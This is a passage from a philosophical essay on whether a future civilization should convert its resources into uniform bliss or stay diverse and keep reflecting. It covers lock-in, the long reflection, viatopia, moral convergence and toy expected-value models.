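4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the systems in daily use still have the same goals.

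MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

This reverses the role of the archive, which now preserves the goal and makes change harder the more faithful it is. The enforcers would also control any reserve, and the surviving deliberators could debate indefinitely without affecting anything. But the constitution can be as complex as its writers wish, and MacAskill thinks the values that could persist include some that contain a recipe for their own revision. The same machinery could enforce an amendment procedure or an expiry date as reliably as a ban. He also thinks rival countries could sign treaties on this model if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty. Some of these treaties would suit both sides, he thinks, and they need not be permanent.

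This argument is about what is possible, and it assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and understand its weights well enough to check. If they could not, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's scheme would work less well. But that would do little to help someone who wanted variety back, since a system that drifts from its original goal has no particular tendency to drift towards hers.

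Regimes in the past fell partly because the world around them kept changing, and MacAskill expects much of this disruption to stop. New inventions have often overturned old powers, but they would become rare once a civilization had discovered almost everything there is to discover. Better forecasting would spare leaders many mistakes and let them prepare for floods and epidemics. A world government would have no rivals. Even without one, defence could become permanently easier than attack, which international relations scholars call defence-dominance. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill thinks star systems might be defensible indefinitely. Civilizations that had stayed diverse could then do nothing to reverse a neighbour's conversion, and the neighbour could not spread it by force. A mistaken conversion would therefore be permanent but confined to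 the converts' own star systems.

### How short-lived control becomes permanent

A group could secure power forever in stages. Suppose the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of ten years in office. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, and the twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity, and he concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. He thinks the American founders might even turn out to have passed it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the institutions that follow enforce liberal values descended from its constitution.

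How convincing this is depends on whether the leaders' risk of losing power falls from each period to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and that each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk. They then have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, they have only a 35% chance of lasting through ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually. Technology that makes control steadily more reliable could produce the falling risk, but much of political history looks more like the constant risk.

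The same process could keep a civilization's options open. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how short periods of reflection might lead to longer ones. A civilization that had begun to optimize could set aside a century for review and use it to arrange a longer review.

MacAskill has reservations about the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some cases he considers central, the people in power could change society whenever they liked but never will. He prefers the definition from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, by which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a serious chance afterwards. Since "notable" and "far fewer" are inexact, lock-in has no sharp boundary, and optimizing can narrow the future a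 little or a great deal.

### Whether the effects would wash out

Many people who think about the long term doubt that anything short of human extinction has lasting effects. Civilizations have always changed, and over thousands or millions of years the effects of any one decision tend to get lost among the effects of others. If the same were true of conversion, premise 3 would fail, because a universe optimized for the wrong thing would eventually turn into something else.

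MacAskill replies that a turbulent past does not guarantee a turbulent future. A roulette wheel spins unpredictably, but the ball always settles in one slot. Much past change came from people dying, from their inability to choose the next generation's values, and from invention and conquest. He expects new technology to weaken all of these. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, leaving about two-thirds, and that most of the fall will come from causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

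He also questions the exception for extinction. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Preventing extinction therefore mainly affects who lives here, and anyone who thinks it important must believe that a human civilization would be better than its replacements. People who make that judgement cannot easily claim that all other differences between futures are unpredictable.

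The washing-out objection is weaker still for hedonium. People who raise it usually accept that extinction lasts, because nobody is left to start a new civilization. Hedonium is similar because it contains nobody who could bring about a change. If nobody guarded it, another species might eventually take its stars and use them differently, but nothing suggests that the newcomers would restore what the conversion had destroyed. The objection has more force against an optimized future that still contains politics, where factions and successors could depart from the plan. Even there, drift would only end the mistake, without recovering the energy already spent or substituting for people acting on what they had learned.

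### Whether the best future would be uniform

The optimized future discussed so far is hedonium, a single thing copied over and over. On the Saturation View, which MacAskill is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, the optimum would contain many kinds of experience, because near-duplicates add less and less value.

In a follow-up to the Forethought draft, MacAskill says that on the Saturation View two identical blissful lives are a lot better than one, with the second adding almost as much value as the first. How varied the best future would be therefore depends on how quickly additional copies lose value. In the toy model of nine cells, the first unit of welfare in a cell adds 1/2, the second 1/6 and the tenth only 1/110, so a civilization soon does better to start on a new cell. For the full theory, MacAskill prefers a much gentler curve. One of his examples stays within one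 part in 10,000 of a straight line even halfway to its ceiling, and he considers the possibility that reaching halfway would take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. The best future would then be varied only for a civilization with enough resources to get near the ceiling, and for any smaller civilization it would still be close to a monoculture.

MacAskill supports the view by asking whether you would rather have an extremely long life filled with a wide range of wonderful experiences or repeat your single best moment again and again without getting bored. He thinks many people would choose the varied life. If variety improves a single life, he sees no good reason why it should not matter across many lives.

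The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees. He defends the total view, on which the better of two worlds is the one with more total wellbeing. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, he argues that one rival view, which subtracts a constant from the welfare of every life, goes wrong because it depends on when two lives count as the same life. His simpler objection to the Saturation View is that turning the uniform world into the varied one requires making particular people worse off and makes no one better off.

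MacAskill gives two answers in the follow-up to the Forethought draft. The first is that his claim concerns the pattern of value in the world, and that a principle strict enough to rule it out would also rule out any value that nature, art or knowledge might have apart from the people who enjoy them. Someone who believes that only welfare matters will accept this implication of Thornley's principle without much regret. The second is that if you choose a varied life over one repeated moment, your experience on Tuesday is less than the best possible, and on Tuesday you could complain on the same grounds. We would think the complaint misses the point, because your life as a whole is richer. But the person who complains on Tuesday also lives the rest of that life, whereas no one lives all the lives in a universe, unless the boundaries between people matter far less than we ordinarily suppose.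 MacAskill is willing to say that, morally speaking, we may all be living one life, though he calls this a poetic way of putting it and does not want to rely too heavily on the metaphysics.

A reader of the Forethought draft argues that variety appeals to us because we count boredom twice. When we imagine a uniform world, we imagine being bored in it, but the thought experiment has already fixed everyone's welfare, and those figures already include any boredom. MacAskill stipulates that nobody is bored, but this reader doubts that anyone can really imagine a life without boredom. Neither side can settle the dispute by examining the example more closely.

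Other critics object that the view is not separable. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* calls a view non-separable if the better of two additions to a population can depend on facts about the people who already exist. How good it is to create a happy person could then depend on how many similar people lived in ancient Egypt, or live now in some distant galaxy. MacAskill accepts this as a drawback of valuing variety at all. He limits it by supposing that each life affects the value only of very similar lives, so Egyptians and aliens would rarely make a difference. The Forethought draft's readers point out that the problem is worst at enormous scale, such as that of a converted universe. They find it especially hard to accept that another case of torture would hardly matter if enough similar torture had already happened. MacAskill calls the treatment of such very bad worlds the strongest argument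 against his view.

The optimum could also contain variety for a reason unrelated to saturation. A commenter on the Forethought follow-up suggests that if relationships make lives go better, and a relationship with your own clone is worth less than one with somebody different, then the best plan would be to copy whole communities, perhaps an improved Earth, rather than one happy person. This matters a lot for premise 3, because a universe of copied Earths contains people who talk, remember and disagree, and any one of those Earths might come to doubt the plan. So how hard a future is to undo depends partly on what it is optimized for, and a future of hedonium would be close to the hardest.

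### A fixed list of valuable kinds

A person who accepted the Saturation View would destroy much less than a hedonist would. She would keep human cultures, since each adds value in some region of the space of experiences, and she would also try to create forms of life that have never existed. But she would need a list of the valuable kinds of experience to spread resources over them, and that list could be wrong.

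Suppose a civilization in the toy model knows only the three kinds in the top row of the grid. Counting the spread to neighbouring cells, these kinds can together light up the top and middle rows, so the value of the civilization's world stays below 6 out of a possible 9. The kind in the middle of the top row would have the same limit on its own, so the other two make the civilization more diverse without raising the limit. Adding the kind in the middle of the bottom row would raise it to 9, but the civilization does not know that this kind exists.

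MacAskill considers the toy model misleading in one respect. In his full theory, each kind covers only a tiny part of the whole space, so an incomplete list is much worse than in the model. He says that even a future of utterly joyful and highly diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if those lives covered a minority of the space. His example is a future with a wide range of human and human-inspired lives, but none of the alien or artificial kinds that might have existed.

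Better exploration alone would not correct the list, because someone has to judge which differences are worth having. MacAskill lets considered moral judgement decide what counts as a separate kind, how far apart two kinds are and how much value each region can hold. One reader of the Forethought draft argues that if computations can have experiences, there may be arbitrarily many distinct ones, including endless mixtures of great joy and great misery. A world full of lives made barely worth living by such mixtures would then never saturate, and it could come out as better than a wonderful one. To resist this, MacAskill has to deny that such differences add much, and a theorist with other intuitions would draw the map differently. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes laying out every possible kind of experience on a map with a fixed structure. MacAskill can answer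 that theorists may redraw his map whenever they find reasons to, but this works only while someone still has the power to redraw it.

A varied optimum may also need firm enforcement. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each want the best possible life and all converge on the same one. This could lose a huge amount of value, and if they cared about variety, they might all prefer an arrangement in which different groups lived differently. Something would then have to stop people from drifting back to the favourite life. If an AGI did this using a list drawn up at the time of conversion, the inhabitants could keep debating ethics but could not add a kind of life that the list had left out.

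### How much of a mistake a civilization could recover

Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends as much on how the conversion is done as on what it produces. In the example, partial reversibility would raise the payoff of 10 for converting when variety turns out to be best, because a civilization that goes back recovers some of the 90 points it lost.

| Share of the loss recovered | Payoff if conversion was a mistake | Value of converting now | Advantage of waiting |
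|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 64 | 36 |
| One third | 40 | 76 | 24 |
| Two thirds | 70 | 88 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The last column also shows the percentage of value that delay can lose before waiting becomes worse than converting now. A civilization that could recover two-thirds of the value lost to a mistake should wait only if waiting loses less than 12% of the total value, compared with 36% if it could recover nothing.

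The remedies multiply one another, so a weakness in one is hard to make up for with the others. Suppose the archive is complete and four-fifths of the resources are still unused when the mistake becomes clear. If there is also a four-in-five chance that somebody is able and willing to go back, the expected recovery is 0.8 × 0.8 × 90, or about 58 points, and the advantage of waiting falls to 13. If the chance is only one in ten, the same reserve gives an expected recovery of about 7 points, and waiting is still ahead by 33. A civilization that wanted to keep its mistakes correctable would therefore have to give its deliberators and their power to act priority over its stores of energy and records.

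These figures also assume that the survivors of a conversion would discover the mistake as soon as a diverse civilization would. A few people living on a reserve, surrounded by machines that keep to the old plan, might learn much more slowly. How much more slowly depends on what there is to learn and how many different people and ways of life learning it requires.

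## What waiting is supposed to teach

The example's 36 points depend on the assumption that a civilization that waits finds out for certain which theory is true. But people could learn a good deal while waiting and still reach the wrong answer. Premise 4 therefore has to be that what they learn will be reliable enough to act on, as well as relevant to the choice.

### The long reflection

*What is existential security* quotes Ord's three-phase plan from *The Precipice*, in which the long reflection comes second. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of permanently destroying its potential is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving that potential. Ord compares the first phase to putting out the current fires and building good defences against new ones before settling down to think.

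Proposals for the length of the second phase vary widely. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes "centuries (or more)" to Ord and perhaps a million years to MacAskill. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggests tens of thousands of years. In an interview that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, which he compares to an individual thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. If civilization lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is closer to about seven hours in an eighty-year life, which still seems modest.

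The comparison shows that a long reflection would take up little of the available time, but not how much time people need to learn ethics. Ord comes closer to an answer in the 2026 discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Ord is optimistic because people have made moral progress over the past three thousand years, even though few had the ability and freedom to think about ethics and those few were often cut off from one another. Ideally, he would allow thousands more years.

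MacAskill wants the reflection to avoid commitments as far as possible, including to any particular method of moral philosophy. It should promote only what seems good on almost any view, such as greater intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. He thinks it would be reckless to build capable AI systems and tell them to work out what is right and do it. He would rather have them supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people make the judgements, at least at first. Ord would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. He says that when the economist Robin Hanson attacks a general ban on new technology, he is criticizing a plan that neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed.

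Critics doubt that people can remove existential risk first and reflect afterwards. According to the forum's entry, removing nearly all existential risk would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions people were going to reflect on. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) makes this argument about enhancement. MacAskill hopes that intellectually augmented people would do the reflecting, but whether to augment people at all must be one of the main questions. Ord concedes that a strict order is a simplification. If the critics are right, people will have to settle part of the question with the reasoning abilities they already have.

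### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, an intermediate state that puts society on track for a near-best future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* he compares viatopia to a teenager's education, which is useful before she knows what she wants to do with her life, and to the high ground that lost hikers should head for when they don't know where they should go. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which means picking an ideal society and aiming for it, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He thinks utopias have a bad record and that piecemeal engineering gives no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive at once.

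The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that a society has primary goods too:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
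- very low levels of catastrophic risk

These goods would help a civilization carry out whatever it decided on, but a rich, peaceful and safe society could still be wrong about what to do with its galaxies. Its ability to learn depends more on other conditions that MacAskill lists separately. People should become more able and willing to reflect on their values, and societies should organize debate so that better arguments win over time. The second condition is difficult to meet because people have to recognize a better argument without already knowing the right conclusion, and it is much less clear how to do this in philosophy than in science, where they can often run an experiment.

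### When reflection can be wrong

Suppose reflection gives the right answer with probability *a*, whichever theory is true, and the civilization follows the answer it gets. There are four possible outcomes.

| Best use of resources | Reflection is | Probability | What the civilization does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bliss | right | 0.6*a* | converts | 100 |
| Uniform bliss | wrong | 0.6(1 − *a*) | stays diverse | 20 |
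| Variety | right | 0.4*a* | stays diverse | 100 |
| Variety | wrong | 0.4(1 − *a*) | converts | 10 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up gives the value of waiting:

60*a* + 12(1 − *a*) + 40*a* + 4(1 − *a*) = 16 + 84*a*

Converting now is worth 64. Waiting is worth 16 + 84*a*, where *a* is the accuracy, so waiting is better only if *a* is above about 57%. At 80% accuracy, waiting is worth 83.2. The next table also shows what share of the total value the civilization could lose by waiting before converting at once became the better choice.

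| Accuracy of reflection | Value of waiting | Compared with converting now | Largest loss it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58 | −6 | none |
| 60% | 66.4 | +2.4 | 3.6% |
| 70% | 74.8 | +10.8 | 14.4% |
| 80% | 83.2 | +19.2 | 23.1% |
| 90% | 91.6 | +27.6 | 30.1% |
| 100% | 100 | +36 | 36% |

The break-even point is above 50% because the civilization already leans towards bliss, and a source only slightly better than a coin toss should not change its mind. If reflection is 57% accurate and favours variety, the credence in bliss should fall from 60% to about 53%, where converting and staying diverse are equally good bets. If reflection is any less accurate, the civilization should convert whatever reflection concludes. Such reflection is useless, but it does no harm as long as people know how inaccurate it is. If the civilization followed reflection that was no better than a coin toss,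 it would get 58 points instead of 64.

People who reflect might also be better at recognizing one answer than the other. If they recognize bliss with probability *c* when bliss is best, and variety with probability *b* when variety is best, waiting is worth 16 + 48*c* + 36*b*. People who have always lived in a diverse civilization might well be biased in favour of it. If they always recognize variety when it is best, waiting is worth 52 + 48*c*, which beats converting now as long as *c* is more than a quarter. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when people are strongly biased, if the bias is against the irreversible step.

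### How variety could produce moral knowledge

The need for time to think doesn't by itself justify staying diverse, since a uniform society could also take that time. The case is stronger if a diverse civilization learns things that a uniform one would miss. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reasons to expect this in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people learn the worth of different ways of life by trying them, so society should allow "different experiments of living". He also argued that a suppressed opinion may be true or partly true, and that people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them.

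A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly argues that moral progress has come from ideas passing gradually through a large network of people with different blind spots, who can point out one another's errors. The reader thinks it very unlikely that one person in a room, or even several hundred people from the same intellectual circle, would arrive at the ultimate theory of ethics.

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how much it could matter to have several independent moral traditions. Suppose a single tradition has a 70% chance of being right about bliss and variety, so waiting for its answer is worth 74.8 points. With three traditions whose errors are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time, and waiting is worth 81.9 points. With five, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and waiting is worth 86.3. Three traditions that copy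 one another are no better than one. If each tradition is wrong more often than not, adding more makes the majority less reliable. When three traditions are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

Real traditions trade, argue and read each other's books, so their errors are never fully independent. The contact that lets them correct one another also makes them more alike. One worry is that a society that leaves much of its thinking to AI systems could end up with a few very prolific participants who all think in much the same way. Its moral arguments could then all come from one source, even if it still had thousands of cultures.

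Experiments in living also teach less about the interests of those who cannot speak for themselves. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much past progress happened because people who suffered discrimination and cruelty protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do this, though humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Neither could digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude, or people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them.

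Most of those who would gain from conversion would exist only if it happened, so they can't tell us what they would gain, while the living can say what they would lose if their world became hedonium. A diverse civilization can therefore discover reasons against converting more easily than reasons for it. Small trials of bliss would help only a little, because hedonium can't describe its experience. A person who returned from a long period of bliss could, but if she recommended it to everyone, the others would have to decide whether she had learned something or the experience had merely changed her.

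### What past moral progress shows

People who expect reflection to work, such as Ord, usually point to history. Most societies once accepted slavery, and almost everyone now condemns it. The World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries for decades, finds that societies shift towards secular values and self-expression as they industrialize and then become knowledge economies. If something keeps driving moral views in the right direction, more time should bring more progress.

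Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence. Modern people got their values from the same history they are judging, so unsurprisingly they see it as progress towards the truth. The agreement could also have causes unrelated to truth. Liberal values might have spread because the industrial revolution happened to begin where it did, because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, or because countries that trade with each other are under pressure to conform. A reader of Dai's essay adds that it is easy to condemn slavery when machines do the work.

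Progress by one standard can be decline by another. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how a total utilitarian might judge the past two centuries. If American women had gone on having at least four children on average, as they did until the late 19th century, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian could regard the missing hundreds of millions of lives as an enormous loss, though hardly anyone lists smaller families among moral failures.

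These doubts lower any estimate of *a* based on history, but not to 50%. Some past mistakes rested on false beliefs about the people concerned, or on arguments that the people making them would not have applied to themselves. Correcting such mistakes counts as learning on almost any account of ethics. The historical record is much less informative about whether people would settle a dispute when nobody is confused about the facts.

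### Whether reflection would bring people to one view

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that today's broad agreement on practical matters is weak evidence of where long reflection would lead, partly because people have reflected so little. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be near each other, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. Future people could also diverge much further than people can today, because they will be able to change their own natures and consult superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities.

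How serious this is depends on what moral truth is. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks. For them, *a* is the chance that reflection finds the truth, and disagreement is a sign that this chance is low. MacAskill said in the interviews that if there is a correct view, he hopes very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they did not, he would be more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter.

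Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but that a moral truth independent of human wishes would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If so, people who suspect that the truth would demand sacrifices might prefer not to find out, much as some people avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity. If moral belief does not necessarily motivate, a civilization could learn the truth and ignore it, so the outcome would depend on who makes the decisions later.

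Antirealists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. Many are subjectivists, who hold that what is valuable for a person depends on her attitudes, or on those she would have after ideal reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if this is right, people have little reason to expect that they will come to value the same things. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Shared human preferences might lead both to favour some kind of bliss, but are very unlikely to lead them to the same one of an astronomical number of kinds.

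The example's two columns leave out this problem. A civilization that correctly chose bliss could still fill its galaxies with the wrong version of it. But this also counts against acting early, because a civilization that converts today has to choose a version too, and knows even less about which one to pick.

A possible reply is that people need not agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, both groups would get a future close to the best possible by their own standards. While waiting, people would then need to learn only what each group wants and what it would accept in exchange. But such bargains work well only when at least one side can be satisfied with a small share. If both sides value every additional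 galaxy as much as the last, there may be little to gain from trading.

### Choosing how to reflect

A subjectivist who waits for her ideal self to reach a conclusion has to decide what makes a self ideal. She might imagine knowing every relevant fact, having no inconsistent beliefs and thinking for a million years, but she would still have choices to make. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much weight she should give her first intuitions relative to a simple theory, which arguments should persuade her, and how far from her present preferences she is willing to end up. Different choices could lead her to different values even if she made no mistake of fact or logic.

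Order could matter as well. Another comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* is about someone who plans to learn everything and has to choose whether to start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. What she reads first will affect how she understands the rest, even if she has a perfect memory and eventually reads it all. She could end up with views she now finds repellent. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would find their idealized selves undesirably alien, an idea they say the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed at greater length.

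A subjectivist, who holds that whatever she ends up believing is right for her by definition, would have to say that *a* in the example is always 100%, even if somebody hypnotized her, since she would be just as sure afterwards. The same commenter illustrates the problem with a story about a man who spends a century looking for the factors of a very large number by the best method he knows. A visitor who has given him some useful hints then hypnotizes him into believing that the number is 2 × 2, and the man thanks him for the information. Another participant objects that the number has factors whatever anyone believes, whereas a person's values may not exist independently in this way. The objection seems right to me, but it leaves the subjectivist without a way to call hypnosis a mistake.

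A subjectivist could instead judge a way of reflecting by her present attitudes, accepting careful study and refusing hypnosis. That rules out the worst cases, but her present attitudes might be narrow, and she would then have no way to discover it. One participant in the discussion takes the middle position that a person's values could legitimately develop in several ways, but that any reasonable process would reject slavery and avoid cults. On that view, waiting could teach her which futures to rule out. If bliss and variety both survived every process she accepted, she would have to choose between them without the help of further reflection.

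*For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, defends reflection without relying on realism. Someone who wants to make the universe as beautiful as possible should think carefully about how to do it, even if she doesn't believe beauty is objective. This is a good reply to the claim that antirealists have no reason to reflect. The argument works best for a person who already knows roughly what she cares about, and less well for a civilization deciding whether to care about beauty or bliss.

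### Whether more time cures flawed reasoners

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, thinks that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad, that they treat morality partly as a competition for status, and that flattery and plausible-sounding arguments easily mislead them. He sees these flaws as a bigger problem than the lack of time that the name "long reflection" suggests. He wants a long process of correcting them before anybody builds extremely powerful technology, and he accepts that the process might fail.

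Extra time removes some errors, but not a bias that everyone shares. If a thousand people weigh an object on scales that all read a kilogram too high, more measurements will make them more certain of the wrong weight. A shared bias would likewise keep *a* low however long the reflection lasted. If manipulation lowered *a* to 40%, following the result would be worth 49.6 points, less than staying diverse forever. Overconfidence makes this worse, because people can ignore bad advice only if they know it is bad.

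The worry applies whether or not realism is true. A realist would say that flawed reasoners miss the truth, and a subjectivist would say that they end up with values their earlier selves would have had good reason to refuse. Another reader of Dai's essay rejects part of the diagnosis because, in their view, morality consists of rules that helped groups survive, and philosophers' theories roughly summarize those rules. On this view, the lack of a satisfactory theory is no sign that people are failing to find something. The reader would replace Dai's complaint with a list of specific questions to answer before doing anything irreversible, which would still give people a reason to wait.

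Ord sees Dai's proposal as part of the long reflection and expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai is less confident. He thinks humanity can become secure only once the correction is mostly finished, because until then people could drift into bad values or end the process early. His main hope is that people seem to have made progress on these flaws in the past, without anyone knowing quite how. He would preserve the conditions in which that happened and give nobody the power to stop it permanently. This is in effect an argument for variety first, although Dai doubts that people reason well.

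Progress might also come from better reasoners. Bostrom has speculated that the human brain is unsuited to philosophy, so that even the greatest philosophers are like dogs that can just about walk on their hind legs. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted thinkers might eventually make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. One of its readers replies that any step of an argument might be wrong, so long reasoning tends to go astray without checks against the world. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being sound, an argument with a hundred steps has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake. Faster thinkers would get through the steps sooner, but the steps would be no more reliable unless the thinkers also found better ways to check them.

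### Learning facts instead of values

While waiting, people could learn facts that would help them choose, even if they settled no question in ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much apparent moral disagreement comes from different beliefs about the facts. Ord includes scientific knowledge in the long reflection because people need to understand what is achievable and which steps would rule out others. If people learned that computers cannot have experiences, for example, a hedonist would have no reason to build hedonium out of them. This may be hard to find out because scientists would first need a reliable test for consciousness.

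People could also invent something that rival theories both rate highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom. Suppose a civilization found a use of resources worth 80 points whichever theory was true. Choosing it would guarantee as much value as the civilization would expect from following a reflection that was right 76% of the time. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such compromises would be this good for theories that each demand one highly specific use of every resource. For example, a theory that demands bliss without memory, language or thought leaves little room for wisdom.

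## Whether a diverse civilization could still convert

A civilization that waits gets its 100 points only if it can act on what it learns. If it concludes after ten thousand years that bliss is best but cannot convert, it gets only the 20 points of a diverse universe. According to premise 2, this will not happen. People who argue for variety first often take the premise for granted, because a diverse civilization seems to have given nothing up.

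Let *k* be the chance that the civilization can convert if it wants to. With perfect learning and the rest of the example unchanged, waiting is worth 0.6 × (100*k* + 20(1 − *k*)) + 0.4 × 100 = 52 + 48*k*.

| Chance of being able to convert | Value of waiting | Compared with converting now | Largest loss from delay it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | +36 | 36% |
| 75% | 88 | +24 | 27.3% |
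| 50% | 76 | +12 | 15.8% |
| 25% | 64 | 0 | none |
| 0% | 52 | −12 | none |

The argument can therefore hold even if premise 2 is quite doubtful. If delay loses nothing, waiting is better as long as the chance of still being able to convert is above one in four. The example also makes value proportional to resources, so *k* can also stand for the share of resources that the civilization is able to convert. A guaranteed ability to convert three-quarters of them is worth 88 points, the same as a three-in-four chance of being able to convert them all. A diverse civilization may therefore keep most of the option's value even if it can no longer convert everything.

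### Owners who refuse

To turn a diverse universe entirely into hedonium, a civilization would have to take apart the inhabitants' homes and possessions, and eventually their bodies. If even one of them refuses, the civilization must either leave her share alone or wrong her.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, explains why people might refuse so firmly. He starts from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's view that our basic interest is more in not being forced into ends we find repugnant than in being able to choose our own. Schliesser doubts that being forced into such ends is the worst fate a person can suffer, but he agrees that it is a very bad one. He complains that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's partial legislators when nobody living has authorized them and future people cannot. A generation that converted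 the universe based on its own moral research would face the same complaint, with far more at stake.

The example's payoffs describe only outcomes, so it leaves out whether the process that leads to them is just or legitimate. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also sets aside whether a great future must come about through such a process. If it must, a civilization might be able to convert everything and still have no right to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill also leave out futures in which people with the correct moral view impose it by force, because they see no reason why those people would be more likely to win.

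How much the owners' rights reduce *k* depends on whether converting any share requires every owner's agreement. Suppose a thousand communities hold equal shares, and each would independently agree to convert with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that all of them agree is only about 37%. But if each community may convert its own share without asking the others, 99.9% of the resources will be converted on average. If the probability that each agrees is only 70%, waiting is worth 85.6 points when communities can convert separately and about 52 when they must all agree.

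Rights therefore block full conversion but allow partial conversion, and can even protect it. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts secure property rights among the institutions that came before the great recent gains in health, wealth and morals. A hedonist with secure title to a galaxy could fill it with bliss even if her neighbours objected. Kukathas's principle gives the neighbours a claim not to take part, but much less clearly a claim to stop her.

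### Settlers out of reach

Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a question sent from one edge to the other would take 200,000 years to get an answer. An exchange with the Andromeda galaxy would take about five million. Settlers this far apart can't hold a practical referendum, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

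The civilization could agree on a plan before anyone leaves, but it would be choosing before doing most of its learning. If it decides afterwards, it has no common procedure for deciding, so full conversion would require every settlement to reach the same conclusion separately and act on it.

A dispersed civilization can still easily convert in part, because each settlement controls what it holds. But the settlements lose the chance to correct one another. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 74.8 points with a single moral tradition that had a 70% chance of being right, and 86.3 with a majority of five independent traditions. Five isolated settlements that each follow their own tradition stay at 74.8 on average. They could still send each other arguments, which would be useful even if they arrived a million years late, as long as the recipients had not already made up their minds and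 built something permanent.

### Rivals who expand fastest

Variety can also disappear without anyone deciding against it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their societies were larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

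Space settlement could repeat this on a larger scale. Groups that use resources for art, contemplation or bliss have fewer left for copying themselves and claiming new stars, so over time they might lose out to groups that only copy themselves and expand. Digital minds that compete for work could lose any trait that does not help them do it, including consciousness in an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom.

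Competition does seem weaker than this today. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make them more competitive. But he gives two reasons why this freedom to be less competitive may not last. First, if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth may eventually bring people back to subsistence, where they can't give up wealth for their ideals. Second, technology now changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to displace the others before the conditions that favour it are gone. Once invention slows, one set could have enough time.

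If owners refuse to convert or settlers have scattered, the civilization stays diverse, which is worth 100 points if variety turns out to be best. Unchecked competition would remove that diversity as well as the option to convert. Suppose it produces a universe of pure expanders with probability *s* while the civilization waits, and that such a universe is worth 10 points whichever theory is true. Waiting is then worth 100 − 90*s* points, which is better than converting now only if *s* is below 40%.

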